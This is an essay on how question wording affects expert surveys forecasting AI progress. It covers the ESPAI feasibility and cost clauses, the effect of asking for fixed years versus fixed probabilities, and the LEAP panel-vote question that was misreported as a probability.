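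HLMI and FAOL both require machines to do the work more cheaply than people. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues introduced the definition of HLMI by noting that AI would have profound social consequences if machines could do every task more cost-effectively. The cost requirement connects a technical achievement to people's jobs, but it also makes the milestones depend on adoption, which respondents are supposed to ignore under the feasibility clause.

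An invented phone-banking system shows how. Suppose it costs $50 million to develop and $1 a call to run, while an operator costs the bank $5 a call. If D is the development cost, N the number of calls over the system's life and r the running cost per call, each call costs

D/N + r.

One bank with 5 million calls would pay $10 + $1 = $11 a call, more than twice the $5 cost of an operator. If ten such banks shared the system, each would pay $1 + $1 = $2 a call. The machine becomes cheaper than operators above 12.5 million calls, which is the $50 million fixed cost divided by the $4 saved on each call. Whether the machine does the work "more cheaply" therefore depends on how many banks buy it.

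If banks begin to replace operators, those who remain may accept less pay. If an operator's cost fell to $2 a call, the machine would need 50 million calls to break even, four times as many as before. Respondents also have to choose which workers to compare the machine with, since a call centre in Manila costs less than one in Manchester.

Respondents can avoid most of this problem by assuming that everyone who could use the machine does. The definition of FAOL fits that reading, since it refers to machines that "could be built" to do the work more cheaply, but the questionnaire doesn't include that instruction. The assumption also doesn't solve the problem for rare tasks. If the whole world needs only 2 million specialised calls of some kind, the development cost alone comes to $25 a call, and a system built for those calls never becomes cheaper than a person charging $5. A general system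 that already handles other calls could take on the rare ones for almost nothing. Because HLMI covers every task, however rare, a respondent who pictures many specialised machines should give a much later date than one who pictures a single general system, even if they agree about how fast the technology will improve.

ESPAI's standard for single tasks has no cost requirement, so it avoids the problem. A lab could spend $100 million on a system that answers ten calls, and phone banking would count as feasible. The 2016 forecasts of 2024 for phone banking and 2031 for retail sales therefore differ in what they require as well as in how hard the work is.

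### Judging what nobody has tried

Building a machine proves that it was feasible. If nobody builds it, the reason may be that it can't be built or that nobody wanted to build it, and an outside observer often can't tell which.

For example, ESPAI asked in 2016 when a program would beat the best human players on new levels of the computer game *Angry Birds*. Researchers hold a yearly competition for programs that play it, but none had beaten the best human players when Zhang and colleagues published their results in 2022. Zhang and colleagues thought the task might already be feasible but that no large organisation had put effort into it, since academic groups with modest computing resources had won the competition in most years. The competition's organisers suspected that the task was not yet feasible because deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, was poorly suited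 to it. Either explanation could account for people still winning.

Zhang and colleagues found the same difficulty with some language tasks, including writing a good history essay and answering simple factual questions better than an expert. They thought language models might already be able to do these things in 2022, but they knew of no one who had tested recent models against the milestones as the survey described them. A few weeks' work could settle such questions, but no one has a particular reason to do it when a task exists mainly as an item in a survey.

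Achieving a milestone shows that it was feasible by then, but not when it became feasible. In March 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games, and Zhang and colleagues counted this as achieving their Atari milestone. By ESPAI's standard, the milestone became feasible earlier, on the first day when a top lab could have finished the work within a year, but nobody knows when that was.

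Forecasters disagree about what machines can already do, as well as about the future. In the 2016 survey, 17 people estimated how many years it would be until there was a given chance that machines could recognise a new object after seeing one labelled picture of it. For a 90% chance, at least one answered zero years and at least one answered 100. Some of that range reflects different views of progress, but a respondent who answers zero believes a lab could already do it.

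Counting only public achievements should remove this kind of disagreement, but it did not do so entirely. One of the 2019 milestones was a machine learning system finding a serious flaw in widely used software by reading its code. The 12 people who gave years put a 90% chance of this anywhere from zero to 70 years away. Someone who thinks it has already happened and someone who has never heard of it can both answer in good faith, although a few hours of searching could in principle show who is right.

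### From "feasible" to "achieved and made public"

Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" in their 2019 questions about single tasks, to make it easier to check later whether a forecast had come true. The change is also the closest thing to a test of how much the feasibility wording matters.

A task can't be achieved in public before it is feasible, so changing the standard from feasibility to public achievement should give the same dates or later ones. Yet when Zhang and colleagues compared the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 13 of the 50% dates were earlier in 2019 than in 2016. The date for a machine-written *New York Times* bestseller moved 24.7 years earlier, from 2059 to 2034. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29.3 years earlier.

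Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a change is informative only if the date moves earlier. If the 2019 date for achieving a task falls before the 2016 date for its feasibility, the 2019 respondents must also expect it to become feasible sooner, by at least the difference between the dates. If the 2019 date is later, respondents may have grown more pessimistic, or they may only have added a delay between feasibility and achievement. Either could explain why the date for *Angry Birds* moved from 2020 to 2022.

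This reasoning can reveal a change in opinion but can't measure the delay L, because the shift in each task's date depends on two unknowns, L and the change in F. If the bestseller date came 24.7 years earlier, F could have moved 25.7 years earlier with an expected delay of one year, or 34.7 years earlier with a delay of ten. The result is therefore compatible with respondents having taken the new wording seriously or not having noticed it.

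A public achievement requires both that a task be feasible and that somebody choose to pursue it, so forecasts of achievements should be more uncertain than forecasts of feasibility. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between the two surveys, but respondents may have become surer about the technology between the surveys, which would hide the effect.

The surveys differed in more than this one phrase, which weakens even the conclusion about opinions. Most of the 2019 respondents were new, from conferences held three years after those sampled in 2016. Some of the descriptions changed too:

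| Task | 2016 description | 2019 description | Effect on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Good enough to make the bestseller list | Reaches the bestseller list | Harder |
| Song | Good enough to reach the US Top 40 | Reaches the US Top 40 | Harder |
| History essay | For a high-school class | Ten pages, for a college class | Harder |
| LEGO | Any set, with non-specialised robot hardware | Any set, with specialised robot hardware | Easier |

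The change for novels and songs is a move from feasibility to adoption, because a book reaches the bestseller list only if a publisher issues it and people buy it. The bestseller date still moved so far that it suggests forecasters really changed their minds about machines that write. Zhang and colleagues give the arrival of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, as a possible reason. The size of the move is less certain than its direction, because Grace and colleagues originally calculated 2049 from the same 2016 answers, ten years earlier than the date Zhang and colleagues got by their own method.

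The most troublesome change was to the years in the questions. In 2016, half the respondents gave the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019, the years were 1, 5 and 10. People may take the years listed as a hint about the plausible range, so shorter ones could lead them to put more probability on earlier dates. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, which were the same in both surveys. Their median answers, which Zhang and colleagues also tabulate, give a less striking result. After allowing for the 3.35 years between the surveys, the median date came earlier for only seven of the 18 tasks, and about four months later for an eighth task.

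The two halves' forecasts for folding laundry moved in opposite directions, although the task's description did not change. Among people who gave years, the median for an even chance went from 5.5 years to 10. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within ten years rose from 55% to 80%. Some rise is natural because ten years from 2019 is a later date than ten years from 2016. But in 2019 one half of the sample gave laundry-folding an even chance within ten years and the other half gave it an 80% chance, when only the question format differed. Groups of 14 to 19 people can disagree that much by luck, but the count of 13 out of 18 still seems to be due in good part to the new years.

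The statistical tests are inconclusive. Each task received 36.5 forecasts on average, and forecasts changed significantly for only three of the 18 tasks when tested individually: grouping unseen objects, the Putnam competition and the Atari games. Those three changes were significant on one of the two tests that Zhang and colleagues used but not on the other. The combined change across all 18 tasks was also significant on the first test but not the second.

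The people who answered in both years provide a better comparison. Those who gave years for set probabilities gave longer times for the same tasks in 2019 than in 2016, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The same test found no sign of a shift in their forecasts for HLMI, where the wording had not changed. Forecasts therefore shifted only where the wording had changed, as one would expect if people add a delay when a question requires a public achievement. This rests on 58 pairs of forecasts for tasks and 27 people for HLMI, and a test that combined both formats found no significant difference for the tasks. Experience since 2016 could also have made people more cautious about laundry or translation without affecting their views on HLMI.

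The 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys used "feasible" again. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates and three had earlier ones. If researchers really had brought their forecasts forward by 2019, they must then have pushed them back beyond the 2016 dates by the early 2020s, while language models were improving rapidly. It seems more likely that the changes to the 2019 questions produced much of the apparent optimism.

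Neither survey randomly varied the standard. Everyone who forecast a single task read "feasible" in 2016 and "achieved and made public" in 2019, and everyone who forecast HLMI or FAOL in 2022 and 2023 read the feasibility clause. An experiment would be easy to add to the next round. Each task in 2023 received around 250 estimates, so splitting respondents evenly between the two standards would leave about 125 estimates for each, more than three times the 2019 average. The difference between the groups would estimate L, the delay researchers expect between a lab being able to do something and a lab having done it. A third group, asked when most employers will use the system, would extend the measurement to adoption.

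### Forecasts of use

Several of LEAP's questions are about use instead of possibility. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 expected generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to assist with 18% of all US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The best estimate for November 2024 was 4.1%.

Assisting with an hour of work is a much weaker standard than replacing the worker, because a person still does the work. Even so, the median expert gave a 25% chance that AI would assist with less than 9% of working hours in 2030. The median expert also expected AI systems to score 75% by that year on FrontierMath, a test whose problems might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Experts who expect AI this capable by 2030 still expect people to work more than four-fifths of their hours without its help.

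The gap between those two forecasts doesn't measure the delay between feasibility and adoption, because one concerns mathematics and the other all kinds of work. To measure that delay, the same people would have to forecast both dates for one activity, such as the year when software could handle a bank's calls and the year when it handles most of them. LEAP's ride-hailing forecast is closer to a forecast of one machine's adoption. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, which assumes that the vehicles are already good enough for some roads and that companies will still be some way from using them everywhere.

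Estimates of current use are also uncertain. The experts who forecast 18% of work hours had been shown a starting figure of 2%, from an earlier version of a study that later gave 4.1%, the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Their forecast implies ninefold growth from 2%, but a little over fourfold from 4.1%. Nobody knows whether respondents who had seen the newer figure would have kept to 18% or raised it. Still, researchers can go on measuring use, whereas they cannot measure when phone banking became feasible.

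A question about the use of AI can include long delays, as with new drugs. LEAP asked what share of sales revenue from recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. A quarter of the experts expected more than half by 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. To count, a drug has to be discovered with the new methods, pass clinical trials, win approval and sell. Two experts who agree about what AI can do in a laboratory could therefore give very different answers if one expects trials and approval to take much longer.

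## Fixed years or fixed probabilities

A survey can ask how likely a milestone is by fixed years, or by what year it will reach fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts (2022) used both versions, one with horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years and the other with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. When AI Impacts used both again in 2023, their 50% dates were 17 years apart. That gap was larger than the 13-year change in the combined date since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

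### One curve read two ways

Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. A fixed-years question asks for F(10), F(20) and F(40). A fixed-probabilities question asks for the values of t at which F(t) equals 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A consistent person who answers 50% for 20 years on the first question will answer 20 years for 50% on the second.

The equivalence fails for people who think the milestone may never arrive. Suppose Maria, the invented respondent, decides there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every task. Her curve then levels off at 70%, so it passes 50% but never reaches 90%. She can still answer any fixed-years question, but she has no year to enter for 90% on the fixed-probabilities form. In the 2023 survey she could have typed "never", which the analysts would have replaced with 100,000,000 years.

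The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) randomly assigns half its respondents to the fixed-years form and half to the fixed-probabilities form, so it can be used to compare the two groups but not to check whether any one person's answers would be consistent across forms. Medians make the comparison fair because, as Adamczewski notes, the median curve is the same whether one takes the median probability at each year or the median year at each probability. If the two groups hold the same beliefs, their median answers should lie on a single curve, apart from chance and rounding.

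### What the two halves answered in 2023

Grace and colleagues report that the 875 people who gave years forecast an even chance of HLMI in 17 years, by 2040. The 837 people who gave probabilities forecast an even chance in 34 years, by 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging everyone's curves, and is seven years after the first group's forecast and ten years before the second's.

The raw answers show the same twofold difference before any curve fitting. Among respondents who gave years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. Joining those points with straight lines gives the probabilities that the other half would have written if the wording had no effect.

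| Years after 2023 | Chance of HLMI implied by the half who gave years | Median chance written by the half who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |

People who gave years put a 50% chance 20 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 40 years away. The 10% dates also differ by a factor of two, at 5 and 10 years.

The gap isn't the same for everyone. Adamczewski also gives the answers near each end of the range, with 15% of respondents beyond them.

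| Respondent | Years until an even chance, from people who gave years | Years until an even chance, from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic end | 7 | 10 |
| Median | 20 | 40 |
| Pessimistic end | 50 | More than 40 |

At the optimistic end, people who gave years saw a 10% chance of HLMI within 7 years, while people who gave probabilities saw the same chance within 10. At the pessimistic end, the figures were 20 and 40 years. The comparison is rough because answers cluster on round numbers such as 10 years and 50%. But if asking for probabilities simply doubled everyone's dates, the optimistic figure would be 14 years instead of 10.

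The effect extends well beyond HLMI. Asked about retail sales, the median person given the year 2043 put a 50% chance on machines being able to do the job by then, whereas about 85% of those asked for the 50% date named 2043 or earlier. For the year 2073 the median probability was 90%, and at least 85% of the people asked for a 90% date named an earlier year. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues had found the effect in all their forecasting questions and in their pilot studies. It appeared again in the 2022 data, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

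Most earlier surveys, including those by Müller and Bostrom and by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier answers. AI Impacts allowed for this in 2016 by comparing them with the median among its own respondents who gave years, which was 2057 for an even chance of HLMI, instead of the combined 2061. The same adjustment turns the 2023 survey's date into 2040. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also given 2040 a decade earlier, for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person.

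### The size of the effect in 2016 and 2019

Two research teams used regressions to separate the effect of the form from that of respondents' backgrounds. Both took the logarithm of each person's number of years until an even chance of HLMI and estimated how much it differed for people who received the fixed-probabilities form. A coefficient of b means that receiving this form multiplies the number of years by e^b.

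Grace and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.34 in the 2016 data. Since e^−0.34 is about 0.71, people asked for years forecast dates about 29% closer than people asked for probabilities did. The standard error was 0.17, so the plausible range is wide, from 1% to 49% closer. The estimate is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.044).

Zhang and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.57 for the 289 people in the new 2019 sample. The multiplier is e^−0.57, or about 0.57, which makes the dates about 43% closer, with a plausible range from 17% to 61%. Their paper reports "57% shorter", apparently because they read the coefficient directly as a percentage. This shortcut works for small coefficients, since e^−0.05 is about 0.95, but fails for large ones. The correct conversion would shorten a 40-year forecast to 23 years, while the published percentage would shorten it to 17. The paper's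 figure for respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia, 49% shorter, seems to contain the same mistake, since the coefficient in the full model is −0.495, which converts to 39%.

Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their results would remain significant after Holm's correction, and they ask anyone citing the results to mention this. The correction guards against results that look significant by luck when many variables are tested at once. The full model has 16 predictors, so the strongest would need a p-value below about 0.003, and the p-value for question form works out at a little under 0.004. It therefore misses narrowly if one counts only that model's predictors. The correction also treats question form as one of 16 variables, although it was the one that the researchers had assigned at random and that earlier data had already shown to matter. The 2019 estimate is fragile on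 its own, but the direction was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 groups were far larger.

The estimates don't show that the effect is growing, although they rise from 29% to 43% and then to the 50% implied by 17 and 34 years. The ranges for 2016 and 2019 overlap too much, and the 2019 survey also used a looser definition of human-level machines and a longest period of 50 years instead of 40.

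Forty-nine people answered in both 2016 and 2019, and each received the same form of the question both times. Their answers show that the form can even determine whether experts seem to have changed their minds.

| Form | People | Question | 2016 median | 2019 median | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Years until an even chance of HLMI | 47 | 40 | 0.86 |
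| Fixed years | 22 | Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 22% | 10% | 0.03 |

The people who gave years barely changed their forecasts. Those who gave probabilities cut theirs by more than half, although an unchanged view should have produced a higher probability, since 40 years from 2019 is a later date than 40 years from 2016. These 22 people seem to account for most of the shift in the group's combined date from 2062 to 2076. Their change also weakens an inference about the wording "achieved and made public", because that inference relied on the steady HLMI forecasts of the 27. Some of these researchers may have grown more cautious in general, in which case the new wording would explain less of the delay they added to individual tasks.

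### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

For full automation of labor (FAOL), the two forms give closer dates than they do for HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent who gave years put a 10% chance of FAOL at 40 years, and the median respondent who gave probabilities put it at 50, which is a quarter longer. For HLMI, the second date was twice as long as the first. At the optimistic end, both forms give a 10% chance of FAOL within ten years. The median dates for an even chance can't be compared because the fixed-years form stops at 50 years. The gap in probability is still large, since the dates from people who gave years imply about a 23% chance within 50 years, compared with 10% from people who gave probabilities.

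The fixed-years form usually gives a later date for an even chance than the fixed-probabilities form. For folding laundry, it did so in 2016 but gave the earlier date in 2019, after Zhang and colleagues had shortened the periods it asked about. The groups were small enough for chance to have contributed.

A survey on another subject found no overall effect. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for the time of the survey, 2034 and 2100, and others gave the years when they expected the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the 50% dates from the two forms did not differ significantly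 (p = 0.88).

The raw medians are less tidy than that test suggests.

| Group | Median chance in 2024, by 2034 and by 2100 | Median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1%, 25%, 70% | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
| US adults | 5%, 30%, 60% | 2030, 2050, 2075 |

Linear interpolation between the probabilities researchers gave for fixed years puts a 10% chance at about 2028 and a 50% chance at about 2071. The median dates from researchers who were given fixed probabilities were 2030 and 2050. The fixed-years form therefore produced a slightly earlier date at 10% and a later one at 50%, and the public's answers follow the same pattern. Linear interpolation is unreliable over the 66 years between 2034 and 2100 because individual curves probably rise faster at first, which may be why the fitted curves show no difference at 50%. The gap at 2100 doesn't depend on interpolation,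 since researchers asked for years gave 2100 as the date for a 90% chance, while those asked for probabilities put the chance by that year at 70%.

A likely reason for some of this, according to Dreksler and colleagues, is that the form that asked for years had no "never" option, which may have produced earlier and less reliable dates. The missing option could matter because, on another question, the median member of the public put a 25% chance on AI systems never having subjective experience. For someone who believes that, the probability never reaches 90%, but people asked for a 90% date still named a year, and their median was 2075.

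### Why the forms might differ

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. Respondents might take the printed years as a hint about when the milestone could plausibly arrive, which would produce the reversal for laundry. Ten years was the shortest period on the 2016 form, which makes it look soon, and the longest on the 2019 form, which makes it look late. The median chance within ten years rose from 55% to 80%, even though the change from "feasible" to "achieved and made public" should have lowered the probabilities.

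Anchoring of this kind can't explain the usual direction, though. The HLMI form stopped at 40 years and the FAOL form at 50, a difference that Grace and colleagues say began as a mistake in an earlier survey. The half who gave years put an even chance of FAOL at 70 years, far beyond the last printed period. Taking the printed years as a hint should therefore have made forecasts earlier, but respondents given printed years gave later forecasts than the other half. At most, the hint made the effect smaller for FAOL than for HLMI, which is consistent with the data.

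A different starting point would explain the direction better. People may start at the bottom of the scale they are given and stop adjusting too early. Those asked for years would start from today and add too few, giving early dates. Those asked for probabilities would start from 0% and not go high enough, giving late dates. This explanation predicts a gap at 10%, 50% and 90%, as in the HLMI medians. It doesn't explain why the gap is smaller at the optimistic end, and no survey has tested it.

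Rounding could also push dates back on the fixed-years form. A person who thinks there is a 3% chance of FAOL within 20 years may well type 0, while the fixed-probabilities form never asks about a chance below 10%. In the 2023 data, the median chance of FAOL within ten years was exactly 0%, and at least 15% of respondents gave 0% even for 50 years. But rounding high chances up to 100% has the opposite effect, and more than a quarter of the respondents who considered retail sales gave a 100% chance by 2073. Rounding small numbers down also can't explain why the median respondent gave only a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years.

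Misreading the boxes would make forecasts look later, as rounding down does. A respondent may treat the three periods as separate and split her probability between them. Suppose she is certain HLMI will arrive within 40 years, and gives it a 10% chance of arriving in the first decade, 30% in the second and 60% in the twenty years after that. She writes 10%, 30% and 60%. The analysts read these numbers as cumulative, which puts an even chance of HLMI about 33 years away, although her actual beliefs put it about 23 years away. The 2023 analysts discarded sets of probabilities that added up to 100% when the same person had also given falling probabilities on another question, because they took this as a sign of continued misunderstanding. An unknown number of people may have passed this check by misreading every question but always writing rising numbers.

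Laboratory research has concentrated on another weakness, which affects people who give years. When psychologists ask for a range that a person is, say, 80% sure contains the right answer, the right answer falls outside it far more than 20% of the time. In 1999 Peter Juslin and colleagues showed that this overconfidence depends on the format. People who had to produce a range were much too confident, and people who judged the probability of ready-made statements about the same kind of quantity were much less so. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people's ranges were narrower than their knowledge justified, and that the problem shrank when they were asked separately for a low, a middle and a high estimate, as in ESPAI's fixed-probabilities form.

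Overly narrow ranges would make the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early but leave the 50% date roughly unchanged. That matches the survey on subjective experience, where people who gave years chose slightly later dates at 10% and much earlier dates at 90%. It doesn't match the HLMI results, where people who gave years chose earlier dates at all three probabilities. If the HLMI ranges were too narrow, something else must have made the whole range earlier.

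The fixed-probabilities question may also suggest that the milestone will come. "How many years until you expect" assumes that the probability will reach each listed value, and a doubter who accepts that assumption gives an earlier date than her beliefs support. The effect should be strongest at 90%, the value that the fewest respondents think the probability will ever reach.

| Explanation | Which answers it distorts | Would the fixed-years form give later dates? |
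|---|---|---|
| Printed years taken as a hint | Probabilities | It depends on the years, and for FAOL the dates should be earlier |
| Starting from zero and stopping too soon | Both | Yes, at every probability |
| Small chances rounded to 0% | Probabilities | Yes, mostly for the near future |
| Periods read as separate | Probabilities | Yes |
| Ranges too narrow | Years | Only near 90%, and the reverse near 10% |
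| Question presumes arrival | Years | Yes, mostly near 90% |

Several of these effects probably operate together, and a survey could easily separate them. It could print 10, 20 and 40 years for some respondents and 25, 50 and 100 for others, and the difference in their answers would show how much the printed years influence forecasts. Adding a "never" box to half of the fixed-probabilities forms would show how much it matters that the question assumes machine intelligence will arrive. Adamczewski points out that respondents only type in numbers and never see the curve that analysts fit to them. Showing respondents their curves and letting them make changes would catch people who had misread the periods. If the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups still disagreed after correcting their curves, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation.

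### Which form is more accurate

Nobody knows whether fixed-year or fixed-probability questions give better forecasts of machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues wrote after the 2016 survey that earlier literature, including work by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, had found differences between the two forms but gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. Zhang and colleagues listed the question for future research in 2022, and the ESPAI team still did not know the answer in the 2024 preprint of the 2023 results.

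Laboratory evidence slightly favours fixed years. In 2008 Ali Abbas and colleagues compared asking for probabilities at fixed values with asking for values at fixed probabilities, and found a small but consistent advantage for fixed values, including in accuracy. It is unclear how far this result applies to surveys about FAOL. Experimenters asking about a quantity with a known answer can choose sensible values to offer, but survey researchers can't do the same for FAOL, because opinions about its date range from a decade away to centuries away. If the years they choose are too early, analysts have to guess the rest of the curve. Still, fixed-years forecasts are easier to check. In 2033 anyone can see whether a machine exists that respondents gave a 10% chance of existing by then, whereas a 50% date of 2043 doesn't become simply right or wrong when 2043 arrives.

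Even if we don't know which form is better, a forecast that doubles when the form changes shows that at least one of the two answers, and possibly both, is far from what the respondents would say after careful thought. Grace and colleagues draw the same conclusion from framing effects in general, and count them as evidence against the accuracy of these forecasts. The ESPAI team averages the two forms in its reports. This keeps the result from depending on one form but doesn't make it more accurate if both are wrong in the same direction.

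### Percentages or "1 in X"

The form of the number can matter far more when the probability is small. Grace and colleagues describe a test in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. Some answered with a percentage, and others gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of various unlikely events as examples. The estimates given as odds were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A million-fold drop would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

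The participants were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers or experienced forecasters. That limits how far the result applies to ESPAI, whose respondents work with numbers professionally. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' training may make them less susceptible, but they don't rule out a similar effect.

The test also changed both the answer format and the information people saw, because those who gave odds had seen examples of rare events. The "1 in X" format makes a million as easy to write as a hundred, while a percentage box encourages answers such as 1% or 5% and makes anything below 1% awkward to type. The examples could have lowered the estimates by themselves, by reminding people how small the chances of familiar disasters are or by working as anchors. The result doesn't show that the lower estimates are better, because people who have just read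 the odds of rare accidents may be thinking more clearly about small probabilities or may only be copying the size of the numbers they saw.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, against 34% of those who had thought little about them. One would expect the opposite pattern if ESPAI's high percentages came from inexperience with small probabilities. But worried people may be more likely to think about the subject, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison can't show how careful thought changes an estimate. No version of ESPAI has offered respondents the "1 in X" form.

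## Asking forecasters what a panel will say

ESPAI has no one to judge whether forecasts came true, so two researchers who disagree in 2033 about whether machines can do "every task" will also disagree about whose forecast was right. LEAP offers prizes for accuracy, so it needs an outcome to score forecasts against.

LEAP resolves its broadest question about AI progress by holding a vote. In this panel-verdict question, respondents forecast what share of the panel will later choose a particular description of the world. The vote lets researchers score the forecasts even though the subject is a matter of judgment, but the forecasts are easy to misinterpret, and LEAP itself misinterpreted them at first.

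### Three scenarios and a vote in 2030

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress" when the Forecasting Research Institute asks the panel in December 2030. The full question, with its descriptions, takes up about three and a half pages of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The scenarios differ in these ways, among others.

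| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take 5 days or less | No human freelancer does better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
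| Cars | None that can drive everywhere | Can go anywhere a human driver can | 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Home robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

For this purpose, an AI system has a capability if it is typically at least as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary for the same time, even if no one uses it. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, which should keep the standard from rising as people get used to better machines.

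Each panelist will cast one vote for the whole table. The instructions acknowledge that progress may be uneven and ask for the scenario that fits best overall. Suppose that in 2030 AI outperforms every freelance programmer but no robot can load a dishwasher. A panelist would have to decide how much the robots' failure matters, and the forecasters of 2025 had to guess how hundreds of other people would decide. One forecaster expected rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics.

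Respondents also had to guess who would vote. The question described a panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy specialists. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. The mismatch probably matters little, because the four groups gave similar forecasts on most questions.

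### Why 23% was not a 23% chance

The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". When the institute published the results in November 2025, it described the first figure as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Maria and Daniel, are asked what share of a panel will choose "rapid". Maria is certain that a quarter will, because she expects ambiguous progress and a divided panel. Daniel thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will transform the world so obviously that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 25%, even though Daniel sees a one-in-four chance of undisputed rapid progress and Maria sees none.

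Daniel answers 25% because LEAP scores estimates of this kind by squared error, the square of the gap between the estimate and the result. The best estimate under that rule is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. His expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19, and any other answer would make it larger. Maria expects no penalty. The survey collected only the estimates, so readers can't distinguish her view from Daniel's.

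More generally, let p be a respondent's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. Her answer should be

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

This equals p if the panel always votes unanimously and correctly. Otherwise, an answer of 23% can come from very different beliefs about AI.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
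|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

All four respondents think rapid progress is unlikely by 2030. The LEAP team's broader conclusion, that most experts expect slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, therefore doesn't depend on reading 23% as a probability, although the meaning of the figure itself does.

### The criticism and the correction

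Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that the institute had dropped the words "best matching" when it reported the results. A world can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two and still fall well short of it. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the LEAP paper, agreed within days to restore the qualification.

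Bouchard then raised the problem of confusing shares with probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Another of Bouchard's examples is a question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The result will almost certainly be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not might therefore answer 100%, the most likely result, though the best answer is about 51% if forecasts are scored by squared error. The LEAP question asked what percentage "will choose" each scenario, and a respondent could reasonably have taken that to mean the most likely percentage, which for Daniel would be zero.

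Murphy defended the use of probabilities by citing research on scoring forecasts against a group's judgment. The institute changed its wording only after titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, took up the argument with Murphy and Ezra Karger, the paper's corresponding author. In a post explaining the error, titotal pointed out that the paper had mixed up three questions. Respondents had estimated the share of panelists who would choose "rapid", but a footnote described the question as asking for the probability that the panel would choose it, and the main text reported the result as the probability that progress would be rapid.

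The probability a forecaster gives an outcome can differ from the probability she gives a panel choosing it, even if she reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if that is correct and 20% likely to choose it if it is not. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

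If the authors could confuse the questions, respondents could too. David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel, admitted he had thought the question was about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. His admission doesn't show how common the mistake was, but the question comes before the long descriptions, and nothing after them reminds the reader what to estimate. The LEAP team had already excluded another question, about AI in school classrooms, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

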